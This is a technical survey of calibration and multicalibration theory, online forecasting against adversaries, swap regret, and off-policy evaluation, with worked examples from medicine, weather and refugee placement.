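If there are too many groups to list, the auditor can use a learning algorithm that usually works well in practice, for instance one that fits decision trees. Theorists model it as an oracle that receives weighted records and returns the group with the highest total weight. Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, works out how much data a learner needs if this is its only access to the groups. (ERM stands for empirical risk minimisation, which means choosing the rule that fits the records best.)

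The number of records needed depends on the VC dimension d of the family, which is the largest number of cases that its groups can divide in every possible way. Okoroafor's algorithm needs about d/ε³ records, while a learner that can go through all the groups needs about 1/ε³ + d/ε². With d = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, the algorithm needs about ten billion records and the learner needs about 100 million.

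When d is at least about 1/ε, no learner that makes only polynomially many calls to the oracle can avoid this overhead. In Okoroafor's proof, a few special groups contain all the information the learner needs, but they are mixed in with exponentially many random groups. For any weights the learner submits, some random group scores at least as well as the special ones, and the oracle returns that group instead. The proof applies only to learners that depend on the oracle, so the problem may be easier for a family with a simple explicit description. Polynomially many calls can also be a very large number, since the bound for Okoroafor's algorithm is about d/ε⁶, which is 10¹⁶ in this example.

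For some families, checking a finished predictor is harder than learning a new one. For each group, the sizes of the biases at all predicted values are added up, and the multicalibration error is the largest of these sums. To compute it, the auditor must find the group with the largest sum while also choosing, for each value, whether to look for predictions that are too high or too low. With 100 predicted values, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of these choices. Okoroafor proves that even approximating the error closely is NP-hard for some families whose oracle is fast. A learner can avoid this problem because its method guarantees a small error without computing it.

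With 100 predicted values, an auditor can still estimate the error to within a factor of 10, apart from sampling error, using fewer than 400 calls to the oracle. The auditor can instead check a stricter condition, swap multicalibration, which allows a different worst group for each predicted value. The auditor can then search the values one at a time, which takes 200 calls. A low swap error guarantees a low ordinary error, so a regulator could use it as a safe test, although some acceptable predictors would fail.

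### Tests that query the predictor

Some guarantees also make the predictor very large. Dwork and colleagues measure its size by the number of components in a circuit that computes the predictions. For tests of size s, outcome indistinguishability leads to the following predictor sizes.

| What the tests can use | Size of the predictor |
|---|---|
| At most the prediction for the case at hand | s/ε² |
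| Also q queries to the predictor, including about other cases | s · q^O(1/ε²) |
| Also the predictor's code | d^(2^O(1/ε²)), where d is the number of bits that describe a case |

The last row assumes that the size of the tests is polynomial in d and the length of the code.

The sizes differ so much because each correction makes the test that found the error part of the predictor. If the tests use only the current prediction, the predictor grows by about the size of one test per round, over roughly 1/ε² rounds. A test that queries the predictor q times must contain q copies of it, so each round multiplies the size by q. With ε = 0.1 and q = 3, 100 rounds would produce about 5 × 10⁴⁷ copies. Tests that can read the predictor's code also get longer as the code does, so each round can raise the size to a power.

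Some of this growth is unavoidable, assuming there is no fast way to count the groups of k mutually connected points in a large network. To prove this, Dwork and colleagues set up a chain of increasingly hard problems for the predictor to solve. A quick test can check the predictor's answers to each problem against its answers to the next easier one. A predictor that passes every test must therefore be able to solve the hardest problem, although none of the tests could do so alone. Dwork and colleagues also conclude that auditors should be able to query a risk predictor, since they can then run much stronger tests than with its past predictions alone.

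### Every subset

The most demanding guarantee would make the predictions right on average on every subset of cases. If no two cases are alike, this is impossible with any amount of data or computation. A set of n records has 2ⁿ subsets, and log 2ⁿ is about 0.69n. Setting log A/ε² equal to n, with A = 2ⁿ, gives a tolerance ε of about 0.83 whatever n is, so more records don't help. Gopalan and colleagues note in their work on calibration decision loss that estimating the expected calibration error runs into the same problem when the number of different predictions is unlimited.

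The goal is achievable if a case has only a few possible descriptions. Ten yes-or-no characteristics define 1,024 types of patient. If all types are equally common, estimating each type's recovery rate to within about one percentage point takes about ten million records. With 20 characteristics, the same precision takes about ten billion.

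## Can the guarantee hold when data arrive one at a time from a changing source?

The sample sizes in the previous section assume that every record is an independent draw from one fixed population. Many agents don't have such a population. For example, the climate shifts, and a bidder's rivals change their prices once they notice how it bids. A forecaster can still keep its predictions nearly unbiased on an agent's selected sets, even if an opponent picks the outcomes to make it fail, but it has to randomise its predictions.

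### The sequential game

Theorists describe the problem as a game over T rounds. Each round has four steps:

1. The forecaster sees a context x, such as this morning's air pressure.
2. It assigns probabilities to the predictions it might make and draws one of them.
3. The agent acts on that prediction.
4. The adversary reveals the outcome it has chosen, which shows what every action would have paid.

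The adversary may know the forecaster's method and everything that happened in earlier rounds, but it must choose the outcome without seeing which prediction the forecaster drew. A guarantee against this adversary also covers milder sources, whether they drift slowly or change suddenly. "Unbiased" now means that the average prediction matches the average outcome over the rounds that took place, because there is no population to average over.

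Hu and Wu explain that the forecaster has to randomise because an adversary could otherwise work out today's forecast in advance. It could then make the day dry whenever the forecast chance of rain is above 50% and wet otherwise, so every forecast would be wrong by at least 50 percentage points.

### Why a guarantee is possible at all

Suppose the adversary had to announce today's chance of rain before the forecaster spoke. The forecaster could repeat that number and would then be wrong only by chance. Over n days these errors add up to about √n, whichever days the agent picks, as long as it picks them without knowing the weather in advance. The minimax theorem implies that, under some technical conditions, moving first is no disadvantage in a game where one player's gain is the other's loss and both can randomise. So the forecaster must have a randomised method that does about as well without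 the announcement.

Noarov and colleagues turn this argument into an algorithm. It starts from a list of events, which are conditions the forecaster can check from the history, the context and its own prediction, such as "the agent chose action a". For every event and every entry of the prediction, the forecaster keeps a running total of prediction minus outcome over the rounds in which the event occurred. In each round, it gives the most weight to the totals furthest from zero, then chooses its probabilities so that the weighted sum of the totals barely grows on average, whatever the outcome. The minimax theorem guarantees that such probabilities exist, because a forecaster that knew the outcome could predict it exactly and add nothing to any total.

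Suppose a walker carries an umbrella when the forecast is at least 50%. So far the forecasts have been too high by a total of 3 on the days she carried it, and too low by a total of 3 on the days she didn't. The forecaster tosses a coin to choose between forecasting 50% and 49.99%.

| Forecast drawn | Total excess on carrying days, if it rains | Total shortfall on other days, if it rains | Total excess on carrying days, if dry | Total shortfall on other days, if dry |
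|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 49.99% | 3 | 3.5001 | 3 | 2.5001 |

Whether it rains or not, the two totals together grow by only 0.00005 on average. The adversary cannot know in advance which side of the cutoff the forecast will fall on, because that depends on the coin. When the events are the actions of a single agent, the forecaster needs to consider at most one candidate prediction per action.

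### Small errors on a list of events

Let n be the number of rounds in which an event occurs, N the number of listed events and d the number of entries in the prediction. Apart from a constant factor, Noarov and colleagues bound the expected size of the total bias on the event, for each entry, by

√(n · log(2dNT)) + log(2dNT)

Dividing by n gives an average bias of roughly 1/√n times a factor that grows very slowly. An average of n independent draws has a sampling error of the same order, so the adversary makes the problem only slightly harder.

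Suppose an agent has three actions, the forecaster predicts the payoff of each, and they play a million rounds. The logarithm is then 16.7, and the formula gives an average bias of about 0.013 for an action the agent takes 100,000 times and about 0.15 for one it takes 1,000 times. Earlier methods had bounds that depended on T instead of n. Such a bound would be worthless for the second action, because √T alone is 1,000, as large as the number of times the agent takes that action.

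If the source changes with the seasons, predictions may be too high all winter and too low all summer but still right on average over the year. The forecaster can keep these errors from canceling out by listing "the agent chose action a in January" as an event, and doing the same for every other month and action. That makes 36 events instead of three, which raises the logarithm from 16.7 to 19.2.

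### Swap regret, for one agent and for many

Unbiased predictions on an agent's selected sets imply low swap regret by the argument for decision calibration, which works for a sequence of rounds just as it does for a population. Noarov and colleagues obtain an average swap regret per round of about

2L · √(K · log(2dNT) / T)

for K actions, where L again limits how fast payoffs change with the outcome. With three actions, L = 1 and a million rounds, this is 0.014. The agent's self-assessed payoff is within half that amount, 0.007, of its realised payoff.

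Serving more agents reduces accuracy only slightly. A thousand agents with three actions each need 3,000 events, and the bound for each agent rises only from 0.014 to 0.017. Computing the predictions takes longer, because the work in each round grows with the number of events. The forecaster also has to know every agent's payoffs to list the events.

Rivkin, Deo-Campo Vuong and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Multi-Dimensional Forecasting for Swap Regret*, remove the forecaster's need to know the agents' payoffs. With two predicted quantities, an agent with k actions divides the square of possible predictions into k polygons, one for each action, and these can be cut into a number of triangles proportional to k. A forecaster that is unbiased on every triangle is therefore nearly unbiased on every agent's polygons. Each agent's total swap regret over T rounds is of order √(kT), ignoring logarithmic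 factors, which is about what the agent could achieve with a learning algorithm designed for its own payoffs.

The method also works for more quantities, with tetrahedra and their higher-dimensional counterparts in place of triangles, and it runs in polynomial time for any fixed number of quantities. But with more quantities, an agent's division may need more pieces, which raises both the regret bound and the running time. For large numbers of quantities, Rivkin and colleagues therefore control the bias for every way an agent with k actions could divide the predictions. The forecaster then has to know the largest number of actions that any agent has. Even with three quantities, three actions and 1,000 rounds, there are about 10⁸³ conditions. The regret stays of order √T because it depends only on the logarithm of that number, about 190, but no computer could go through them all.

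### Why full calibration takes longer

Full calibration requires the average outcome to match the forecast at every value the forecaster uses. The usual measure of total error over T rounds is T times the expected calibration error (ECE).

Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a randomised forecaster can keep this total to about T^(2/3). *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* explains the exponent using the minimax argument. Suppose the forecaster knows each day's true chance of rain and rounds it to the nearest multiple of 1/m. Rounding adds an error of up to about T/m. Each of the m values also occurs on about T/m days and has a random error of about √(T/m), so the random errors total about √(mT). Over a million days the best choice is m = 100, and each source of error then contributes about 10,000, which is T^(2/3).

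A forecaster can do better by departing slightly from the true chances. If it has rained too often on days with a 30% forecast, the forecaster can announce 30% on a day when the chance is only 28%, so that the new error offsets the old ones. Theorists study how much this can achieve through a board game played on a row of cells. One player points to an empty cell. The other may erase minuses to its left and pluses to its right, and must then put a plus or a minus in the cell. The remaining signs represent biases that the forecaster failed to cancel.

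In 2025 this approach first brought the exponent below 2/3, but the proof gave no specific value. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) gives the first explicit figure, T^0.66295. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (Zhang, 2026) gives a polynomial-time method, but it takes on the order of 10¹⁵ steps for 10,000 rounds. Zhang also reports the best known lower bound, T^0.54389. Nobody knows where the optimal exponent lies between 0.54389 and 0.66295, but it is above the 1/2 that is possible for a list of events.

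The difference is much larger for vectors. Rivkin and colleagues cite a classic bound of T^((d+1)/(d+2)) for predictions with d free entries. For the probabilities of 11 categories, d is 10, and with that bound, reducing the average error to 0.1 takes about 10¹² rounds. Better methods exist, but *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses* (2026) describes two results from 2025 showing that, with enough categories, the number of rounds must grow exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

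### How decision-based measures avoid the barrier

Calibration error can be large even when no agent suffers from it. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) therefore defines a forecaster's U-calibration error as the most that any agent with bounded payoffs would have gained by ignoring the forecasts and always taking the one action that was best given how often it rained overall.

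A forecaster can score well on a standard measure such as squared error and still lead a user to poor decisions. Suppose it rains on half of the days, and a forecaster always announces 0% or 100% and is right on 80% of wet days and 80% of dry ones. Its mean squared error is 0.2, better than the 0.25 of a constant 50% forecast. The umbrella user with a cutoff of 10% leaves her umbrella at home on the 0% days, gets wet on a fifth of them and loses 0.10 a day on average. She would have lost only 0.05 by carrying it every day. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that every bounded score of this kind has the same weakness.

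They also construct a forecaster whose total U-calibration error is of order √T. Hu and Wu describe its predictions as leading each agent to act as if running Hedge, a standard learning algorithm that gives more weight to actions that have done better so far. The forecaster doesn't need to know any agent's payoffs. For K possible outcomes, the total error is of order K√T, but the guarantee is then slightly weaker because it bounds each agent's expected loss, not the expected loss of whichever agent does worst.

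Low U-calibration error doesn't guarantee that an agent will estimate its own payoff accurately. A forecaster who says 25% on every dry day and 75% on every rainy day has a U-calibration error of zero. An agent that earns 1 each time it correctly decides whether to carry an umbrella would expect to earn 0.75 a day based on these forecasts, but it actually earns 1.

Calibration decision loss is stricter, since it compares the agent's results with those from the best remapping of the forecasts instead of a constant. Hu and Wu show that a forecaster can keep the average loss to about log T/√T for all agents at once, however many actions they have. Their method may have a larger ECE than the best calibrated forecasters, but errors far from an agent's cutoff cause that agent no loss. Suppose the method uses 100 evenly spaced values over 10,000 days, each on 100 days, and each value is off by 10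 percentage points. The ECE is 0.1, but an agent with a cutoff of 50% loses at most about 0.02 a day. Over 100 million days, with 10,000 values that are each off by 1 point, the ECE falls to 0.01 and the loss to 0.0002. The loss shrinks with the square of the error, because a smaller share of the values is close enough to the cutoff to matter and each mistake causes a smaller loss.

A third way round the barrier is to use smooth calibration error, which treats nearby forecasts as the same. Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, prove that the best possible total error is of order √T. Fair coin flips alone don't force an error that large, because the forecaster can keep compensating for past errors with slightly biased predictions. Their adversary therefore raises the chance of rain whenever it has rained more than forecast. To compensate, the forecaster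 then has to overstate chances that are already high, and at other times understate low ones, and this pattern adds to the smooth calibration error. If the running total still gets large, the adversary makes it rain every day from then on (or never, if the error is in the other direction), so the total can't shrink again. But a low smooth calibration error protects only agents whose actions change gradually with the forecast, as the example of 50.01% and 49.99% showed.

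### Three groups that force a larger error

Multicalibration requires predictions to match average outcomes at every predicted value within every group. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* proves that three groups whose membership depends on the prediction are enough to force a total error of order T^(2/3) over T rounds, even though the groups don't overlap and the adversary fixes its strategy in advance.

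In a version with a million rounds, the context is the true chance of rain. It cycles through 25%, 26% and so on up to 75%, so each of the 51 values comes up about 19,600 times. The forecaster therefore knows the right answer in every round. The groups depend on how far its prediction v is from the context x:

| Group | Condition, with a margin of 0.1 percentage points |
|---|---|
| Overshoot | v is at least x plus the margin |
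| Undershoot | v is at most x minus the margin |
| Honest | v is within the margin of x |

The proof considers two cases.

The forecaster deviates in at least a quarter of the rounds. Overshoots belong to the first group and undershoots to the second, so they can't offset each other, and each adds at least 0.001 to the size of its group's expected bias. The 250,000 deviations add up to at least 250, so at least one of the two groups has an expected bias of size 125 or more.

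**If the forecaster is honest in more than three quarters of the rounds**, random variation in the weather still causes error. In 19,600 rounds with the same chance of rain, the number of wet days typically differs from its expected value by about 53. Across the 51 contexts, this adds up to about 2,700 if the forecaster is always honest. Small shifts within the margin can remove at most 1,000 of that. Errors from different contexts can't cancel, since no prediction is within the margin of two of them. The trick of announcing 30% when the chance is 28% now counts as an overshoot. Even if the forecaster occasionally deviates at moments it picks based on past errors, the proof shows that the remaining error is of the same order.

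As the number of rounds T grows, the number of contexts grows as T^(1/3) and the margin shrinks as 1/T^(1/3), so the error is of order T^(2/3) in both cases. Existing algorithms achieve this rate up to logarithmic factors. Multicalibration is strictly harder than full calibration, which is possible with error of order T^0.66295, slightly below T^(2/3).

So few groups can force an error close to T^(2/3) only if they depend on the prediction. If three groups depend only on the context, a case can belong to them in at most eight combinations, and the context determines which one before the prediction is made. A separate calibrated forecaster can then handle each combination. With a rate of T^0.66295 for each, the total error is at most about twice that of a single forecaster, and the exponent doesn't change. This method fails for the overshoot group, because whether a case belongs to it isn't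 known until the prediction is made. It also fails if the number of context-only groups increases with T, because the number of combinations then grows too fast. About (log T)³ such groups are enough to force an error close to T^(2/3) again.

### What an agent has to pay for

The same three groups would cause no problem as entries in a list of events, because the forecaster would then need only a correct average in each group instead of a match at every value. In the example, positive and negative errors from different contexts cancel, so an always honest forecaster's errors add up to about 380 over the whole honest group, compared with 2,700 when each context counts separately.

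| Requirement for predictions of a single number | Total error, apart from logarithms | Fall in average error when the record is 1,000 times longer |
|---|---|---|
| One correct average for each listed event | √T | 32-fold |
| Low U-calibration error or calibration decision loss | √T | 32-fold |
| Full calibration | between T^0.544 and T^0.663 | between 10-fold and 23-fold |
| Multicalibration on prediction-dependent groups | T^(2/3) | 10-fold |

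An agent that knows its own selection rule needs only the first row, even if the rule combines the prediction with other information. Multicalibration is worth using mainly when the forecaster doesn't know which cutoffs people will apply within each group.

### Opponents that plan ahead

Swap regret compares the agent's actions with alternatives while holding the outcomes fixed. If the outcomes come from another player, different actions might have changed them, and that player may also exploit an agent whose responses it can predict. In an ordinary repeated game, low swap regret limits this exploitation. An opponent that plans ahead can earn, on average, hardly more per round than it would by openly committing to one strategy and letting the agent best-respond.

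In *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games*, Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos (2026) show that this changes when the agent has a budget for the whole game, as bidders in advertising auctions do. The best response is then often a mixture, such as bidding high with probability 37% and staying out otherwise. The probability can take any value, so there is no short list of actions to check. Fikioris et al. instead track forecast errors conditional on the agent's exact mixture, an approach they call response calibration, and prove that the opponent's extra gain over T rounds is at most of order √T.

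With a budget, however, an agent can have no response-calibration error and still lose an amount proportional to T, even against an opponent that draws its moves from the same distribution in every round. Two wrong forecasts can lead to the same cautious action, so their errors cancel and the agent never discovers an action that it could afford on average. Fikioris and colleagues add a second condition, which gives errors about costs more weight when the budget is tight. An agent that meets both conditions resists manipulation and also has regret of order √T, provided the opponent's behaviour changes only a few times. No method can guarantee low regret against every opponent, because an agent with a budget can't know whether to spend now or save for better opportunities later.

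## What if the agent sees only the outcome of the action it took?

Most of the methods so far assume that each record includes the payoff of every action. That is true for someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, because the weather reveals the payoff of both choices. But a doctor who gives a patient one drug doesn't find out what the other would have done. An agent in her position can check its predictions only for the actions it takes.

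### What the records leave out

In the two-drug example, the doctor corrected only the predictions for the drug she chose, and she ended up giving everyone drug 2. She could make no other corrections from her own records, because they showed outcomes only for the drug she gave. Before she switched severely ill patients to drug 2, she had never given it to any of them, so her records contained no evidence for the predicted 40% cure rate she relied on.

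She will discover any mistake in that prediction once she starts using the drug. But she never gives drug 1 to mild cases, so she can't learn from her records that she underestimates it for them.

Checking decision calibration's two guarantees therefore requires different data. The doctor can compare her self-assessed payoff with her realised payoff using only the outcomes of the actions she chose. To rule out swap regret, she also needs to know how the alternatives would have turned out in the same cases.

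### Weighting the logged cases

Older records can make up for the missing outcomes if the earlier decisions were partly random. Suppose a hospital's log contains each patient's information X, the action A the patient received, and its outcome Y. Suppose the hospital also knows π(b | x), the probability that its old policy gave action b to a patient with information x.

Let κ be the new selection rule, p_b(X) the predicted payoff of action b, and Y_b the payoff b would bring. The audit needs the average error for b on the selected set for action a:

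E[(Y_b − p_b(X)) · 1(κ(X) = a)]

The log shows Y_b only for patients who received b. Inverse probability weighting leaves out everyone else and divides each remaining case by its probability:

E[(Y − p_b(X)) · 1(κ(X) = a) · 1(A = b) / π(b | X)]

The two expressions are equal. Among patients with the same x, a share π(b | x), chosen at random, received b. Their average outcome is therefore what the average would have been if all patients with that x had received b. Leaving out the others multiplies the total by π(b | x), and dividing by π(b | x) reverses this. Averaging over x gives the first expression.

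Suppose the doctor now prefers drug 2 for everyone and wants to check the predictions for drug 1, which are 0.2 for severe cases and 0.5 for mild ones. A log covers 1,000 severe cases and 1,000 mild ones. The old policy gave drug 1 to 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones.

| Patients | Received drug 1 | Predicted cures | Actual cures | Difference | Weight | Weighted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
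| Severe | 900 | 180 | 180 | 0 | 1.11 | 0 |
| Mild | 100 | 50 | 80 | 30 | 10 | 300 |

Dividing 300 by all 2,000 patients gives 0.15, the same correction as with complete records. Without the weights, the average error among the 1,000 patients who received drug 1 is only 0.03, because few of them were mild cases.

The same method can estimate the realised payoff of a rule that nobody has tried. The agent computes the rule's self-assessed payoff, then adds the weighted average error on the actions the rule would choose. Statisticians call this estimate doubly robust. As Bastani and colleagues explain in their work on refugee matching, the estimate is right on average however bad the predictor is, although a bad predictor makes it noisier.

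### What the weights cost

If the old policy gave a drug to 1% of patients, each recorded case of treatment gets a weight of 100. A log of 10,000 patients then contains about 100 who received the drug, and one more cure among them raises the estimated cure rate by one percentage point. If outcomes have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.05. It would be 0.005 if the log recorded how all 10,000 patients would have responded to the drug. Reaching that precision with weighting takes a million patients. If the new rule also chooses the drug for only 1% of patients, as few as one case in 10,000 may be useful.

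The problem gets worse with more actions. In the simulation with 43 American locations, a plan assigned each of 1,000 refugees to a location. If the locations were equally large, only about 23 of the refugees would have gone to their recommended location by chance. The weighted estimates were right on average, but varied too much to show whether the plan worked.

Bastani and colleagues consider such medium-sized data sets the most dangerous because they are large enough to train a model that looks accurate and calibrated, but too small for a weighted estimate to show that the model's predicted benefits are wrong. Of the 53 papers in their survey that relied on a model's predictions to estimate a benefit, 25 cited the model's accuracy to defend the estimate, seven cited its calibration, and none used data from a randomised trial.

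### What the weights assume

The hospital has to know the probabilities, as it would after a randomised trial. It can try to estimate them from ordinary records, but the estimates are misleading if past decisions depended on something nobody recorded. If doctors tended to give drug 1 to patients who looked strong, the weighted average overstates the drug's benefit, because it includes recoveries that were due to the patients' strength.

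The probability of each action that the audit covers must also be above zero, because weighting cannot recover the outcomes of actions that were never taken. This rules out the logs of an agent that always best-responds, since it takes one action with certainty.

Some other conditions are less demanding. The logged outcomes must not have influenced the new rule, so analysts usually develop the rule on one part of the data and evaluate it on another. One patient's treatment must not affect another's outcome, and future patients must resemble those in the log.

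An agent can create usable records by sometimes taking an action it would otherwise reject. Suppose the doctor gives the rejected drug to a random 1% of 10,000 patients. She gets 100 records, and if the drug's cure rate is 20 points lower, about 20 fewer patients are cured. If she gives it to 10% instead, the standard error of her cure rate estimate falls from 0.05 to 0.016, but that number rises to about 200.

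### Predictions that depend on the decision

Schools in the United States use early warning systems to identify students who may not graduate. If a school helps a student because of a correct warning and the student graduates, the warning looks wrong. Kim and Perdomo (2022) avoid this problem in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* by predicting the probability of the outcome for each student under each possible decision. They assume that the decision can change the outcome but not the student's characteristics.

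They then adapt the two conditions behind omniprediction, decision OI for the agent's own rule and hypothesis OI for each competing rule. Both now require simulated losses to match true losses after the decisions have affected the outcomes. The earlier proof still works, so best-responding does about as well as any competing rule, or better. The result holds even for opposite goals, such as raising and lowering the same outcome.

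A version of the main example shows why the agent has to check competing rules. A school has two equally common types of student and two programmes. Students graduate 80% of the time in the programme that suits their type and 20% of the time in the other. The school assigns programmes at random and fits a standard model that adds one effect for type and one for programme. Neither matters by itself, so the model predicts 50% for every student in either programme. If the school then puts all students in the same programme, half of them graduate, as predicted. The school finds the mistake only if it checks the rule that matches students to programmes, for which the model predicts 50% and the weighted data give 80%.

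Kim and Perdomo's algorithm audits and corrects the predictor as the audit-and-patch loop does. It needs data from decisions made at random, with known probabilities that are never zero. A school can use one such data set to evaluate many rules without trying each in practice, because the number of records needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules.

In their bound, the number of records also grows with the square of the number of decisions, so 20 programmes would need 100 times as many as two. They weren't looking for the tightest bound, and the real factor is probably closer to ten, because the variance of the weighted average grows only in proportion to the number of decisions. The agent's own rule takes more records to check than the competing rules, because it changes with each correction and the analysis uses fresh data every time. Their paper leaves open how to learn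 such a predictor from ordinary records, without randomised decisions.

### Choosing a policy that the data can check

Weighted estimates are noisiest when a new policy differs greatly from the old one. An optimiser that picks the action with the highest prediction therefore tends to produce a policy that is overrated and hard to evaluate. In *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025) choose the policy with its later evaluation in mind.

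Their method trains a model on one part of the data to predict the mean and variance of each action's outcome. It then looks for policies with the best trade-off between the expected improvement and its z-score, which is the improvement divided by its standard error. Finally, it evaluates the chosen policy with weights on the other part of the data. Nearly all of the best trade-offs are randomised policies. With one treatment, the method starts from the old probability of treating each person and moves it up or down in proportion to

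predicted effect / variance of the weighted estimate of that effect

until the probability reaches 0 or 1. People whose outcomes are very noisy stay close to their old probability.

Suppose a treatment raises the average outcome from −0.1 to +0.1 in each of two groups of 100 people. The standard deviation is 0.5 in one group and 2 in the other, and the old policy treated each person with probability 1/2. Treating everyone would raise the average outcome by 0.10, but the standard error is also 0.10, so the data would be weak evidence of a gain. The policy with the highest z-score treats everyone in the less noisy group and 53% of the other. Its expected gain is only 0.053, but its standard error is 0.026, so its z-score is about 2.

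The main test used data from a trial that randomly assigned about 680,000 pharmacy customers to receive one of 22 text messages encouraging flu vaccination, or no message. After leaving out incomplete records, the researchers trained their model on 474,667 people and kept 203,429 for testing. The model predicted that sending each person the best message would increase the vaccination rate by 20%. The weighted estimate of the increase was 3.5% and not statistically significant. Only about one person in 23 had happened to receive the message this policy would have chosen.

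One of the new method's policies also gained about 3.5%, but its gain was significant at the 95% level. Another gained about half as much, significant at the 99% level. Bastani and colleagues seem to have picked these two policies by their test results, even though they advise users to choose one policy beforehand. Picking them this way would make the evidence somewhat weaker than the significance levels suggest.

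They also simulated refugee placement, where they knew the true outcomes. When no placement policy could improve employment, the model still predicted large gains, but none of the new method's policies passed the significance test. When small gains were possible, the usual approach produced no significant improvement, while the new method found policies whose improvements were significant at up to the 99% level.

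The method doesn't correct the predictor, which still greatly overestimated how well the new policies would perform in the vaccination test. Anyone predicting what such a policy will achieve still needs the weighted estimate.

### Calibration before and after deployment

Many medical models predict an outcome under the care that patients received in the past. If doctors use the predictions to change that care, the outcomes change too. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) proves that if a model is calibrated both before and after this change, then for each group of patients, either the treatment stayed the same or it changed where it had no effect on the outcome.

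The theorem assumes two groups of patients, an old policy that treated everyone or no one, and a new policy that treats only the group with the higher prediction. The two groups must then have different predictions, so if the predictions are calibrated both before and after deployment, each group's prediction equals its outcome rate under both policies. Its outcome rate therefore did not change, even if its treatment did.

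With more groups, some patients with the same prediction may gain while others lose. But their average outcome still can't change if the model is calibrated both times and the patient population stays the same.

A model can do harm and still score well on another common measure. Suppose a hospital gives radiotherapy to all patients with advanced cancer, half of whom have fast-growing tumours. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a 40% chance of surviving six months with radiotherapy and a 20% chance without it. Patients with slow-growing tumours have a 60% chance either way. A calibrated model predicts 40% for the first group and 60% for the second. To spare patients with poor prospects the side effects, the hospital starts treating only those with a predicted chance above 50%. The patients who would benefit no longer get radiotherapy, and overall survival falls from 50% to 40%.

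Doctors often judge such models by how well they rank patients, using the probability that a random survivor had a higher prediction than a random non-survivor (counting ties as half). In this example, that probability rises from 0.60 to 0.71, because the patients with the lower prediction now survive even less often. A calibration check would reveal the change, since only 20% of the patients with a prediction of 40% survive.

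But calibration also fails when a model's predictions lead to better outcomes. Suppose a model correctly predicts a 30% risk of a heart attack for untreated patients, and in response doctors give them a drug that halves the risk. Only 15% have a heart attack, so the model is no longer calibrated. Withdrawing it for that reason would be a mistake, because its predictions helped prevent heart attacks.

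A model that stays calibrated can still be useful for treatment decisions if the outcome isn't all that matters, although Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude otherwise. If the hospital had instead stopped treating the patients with slow-growing tumours, survival would have stayed the same and the model would have remained calibrated, but these patients would have avoided the side effects.

### Testing a deployed agent

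The theorem applies to predictions of what happens under the old policy. A predictor that is correct for every action stays correct when the agent changes its choices, because the probability of survival with radiotherapy doesn't depend on how many patients receive it. A calibration test of a deployed agent should therefore compare each outcome with the agent's prediction for the action it took. If the test instead uses predictions of what would have happened without the agent, a useful agent should fail it.

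An agent can pass the right test and still choose badly, as the doctor who gives everyone drug 2 does. Randomly trying rejected actions would reveal the better choices, but this may be unacceptable when those actions are dangerous. For example, a safeguard that lets through one in every hundred actions it classifies as harmful would produce evidence about its mistakes, but would also allow some of the harm it is meant to prevent.

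Evaluators can find out whether an agent helps overall without knowing what each rejected action would have done. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving a random selection of doctors or clinics access to a model and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of patients treated without it. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment is easier, but other changes in care over the same period can distort the result. The researchers also point out that American and European regulators' guidance on medical AI focuses on monitoring predictive performance, which would not reliably detect a model like the one in the radiotherapy example.

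## What have experiments shown?

When researchers correct a predictor for the decisions people make with it, people usually estimate their own losses much more accurately, but their decisions improve only a little. Two studies from 2021 show this most clearly because they measured both effects.

### Hospitals with different losses

Zhao and colleagues tested their algorithm on HAM10000, a public collection of about 10,000 images of skin lesions. A neural network gave each image a probability for each of seven conditions, and its top choice was right about 90% of the time. The researchers used about 15% of the images to correct the predictions and another 10% to test the result. They simulated hospitals with different priorities by drawing 500 random loss functions, each with three actions. Each simulated hospital chose the action with the lowest expected loss according to the predictions,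 as the theory assumes.

Another test used a hospital that only decides whether to treat, with a loss function that reflects medical knowledge. Before the correction, the hospital generally lost far more than it expected. Afterwards, its actual loss almost matched its expected loss. Across the 500 random losses, both the average and the largest gap between expected and actual loss shrank, mostly within about five rounds. These gains came on top of temperature scaling, a standard correction that makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme by a common factor. They were also larger than the gains from Dirichlet calibration, a more flexible method that can move probability from one condition to another.

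The decisions themselves changed much less. The average loss fell slightly, and the network's accuracy rose by about 0.4 percentage points.

On ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, Zhao and colleagues corrected well-known networks with 40,000 images and tested them on 10,000. The gap shrank with both 10 and 1,000 categories, and accuracy rose by about 0.3 points. But with 1,000 categories the benefit was smaller, the algorithm needed more rounds, and it overfitted more, meaning that improvements on the first set of images carried over less well to the second. This isn't surprising with only about 40 images per category. Dirichlet calibration worked with 10 categories but failed badly with 1,000.

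Random loss functions provide a broad but unrealistic test, since some assign a smaller loss to missing a melanoma than to treating a harmless mole. The results therefore show that the correction works for many different users at once, but they are weaker evidence of what any real hospital would gain.

In *Reliable Decisions with Threshold Calibration*, Sahoo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) studied forecasts that give a full probability distribution for a quantity, such as how many days a patient will stay in hospital. A forecaster usually counts as calibrated if half of all stays turn out shorter than the forecast median, 90% turn out shorter than the forecast 90th percentile, and so on. Suppose the hospital books a new patient whenever the forecast gives the current one at least a 70% chance of leaving within three days. Threshold calibration requires the percentiles to be right among the patients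 who trigger a booking and, separately, among those who don't, and it requires this for every such rule.

Sahoo and colleagues tested threshold calibration on intensive-care records, on estimates of local wealth from satellite images (which could guide the allocation of aid), and on four standard data sets. For each, they simulated 2,500 decision makers with different thresholds and different losses for false positives and false negatives. Threshold calibration reduced the gap between expected and actual loss more than any alternative tested, while ordinary calibration sometimes widened it. The actual losses were mostly about the same with and without the correction, and the researchers warn that estimating losses accurately is not the same as making good decisions.

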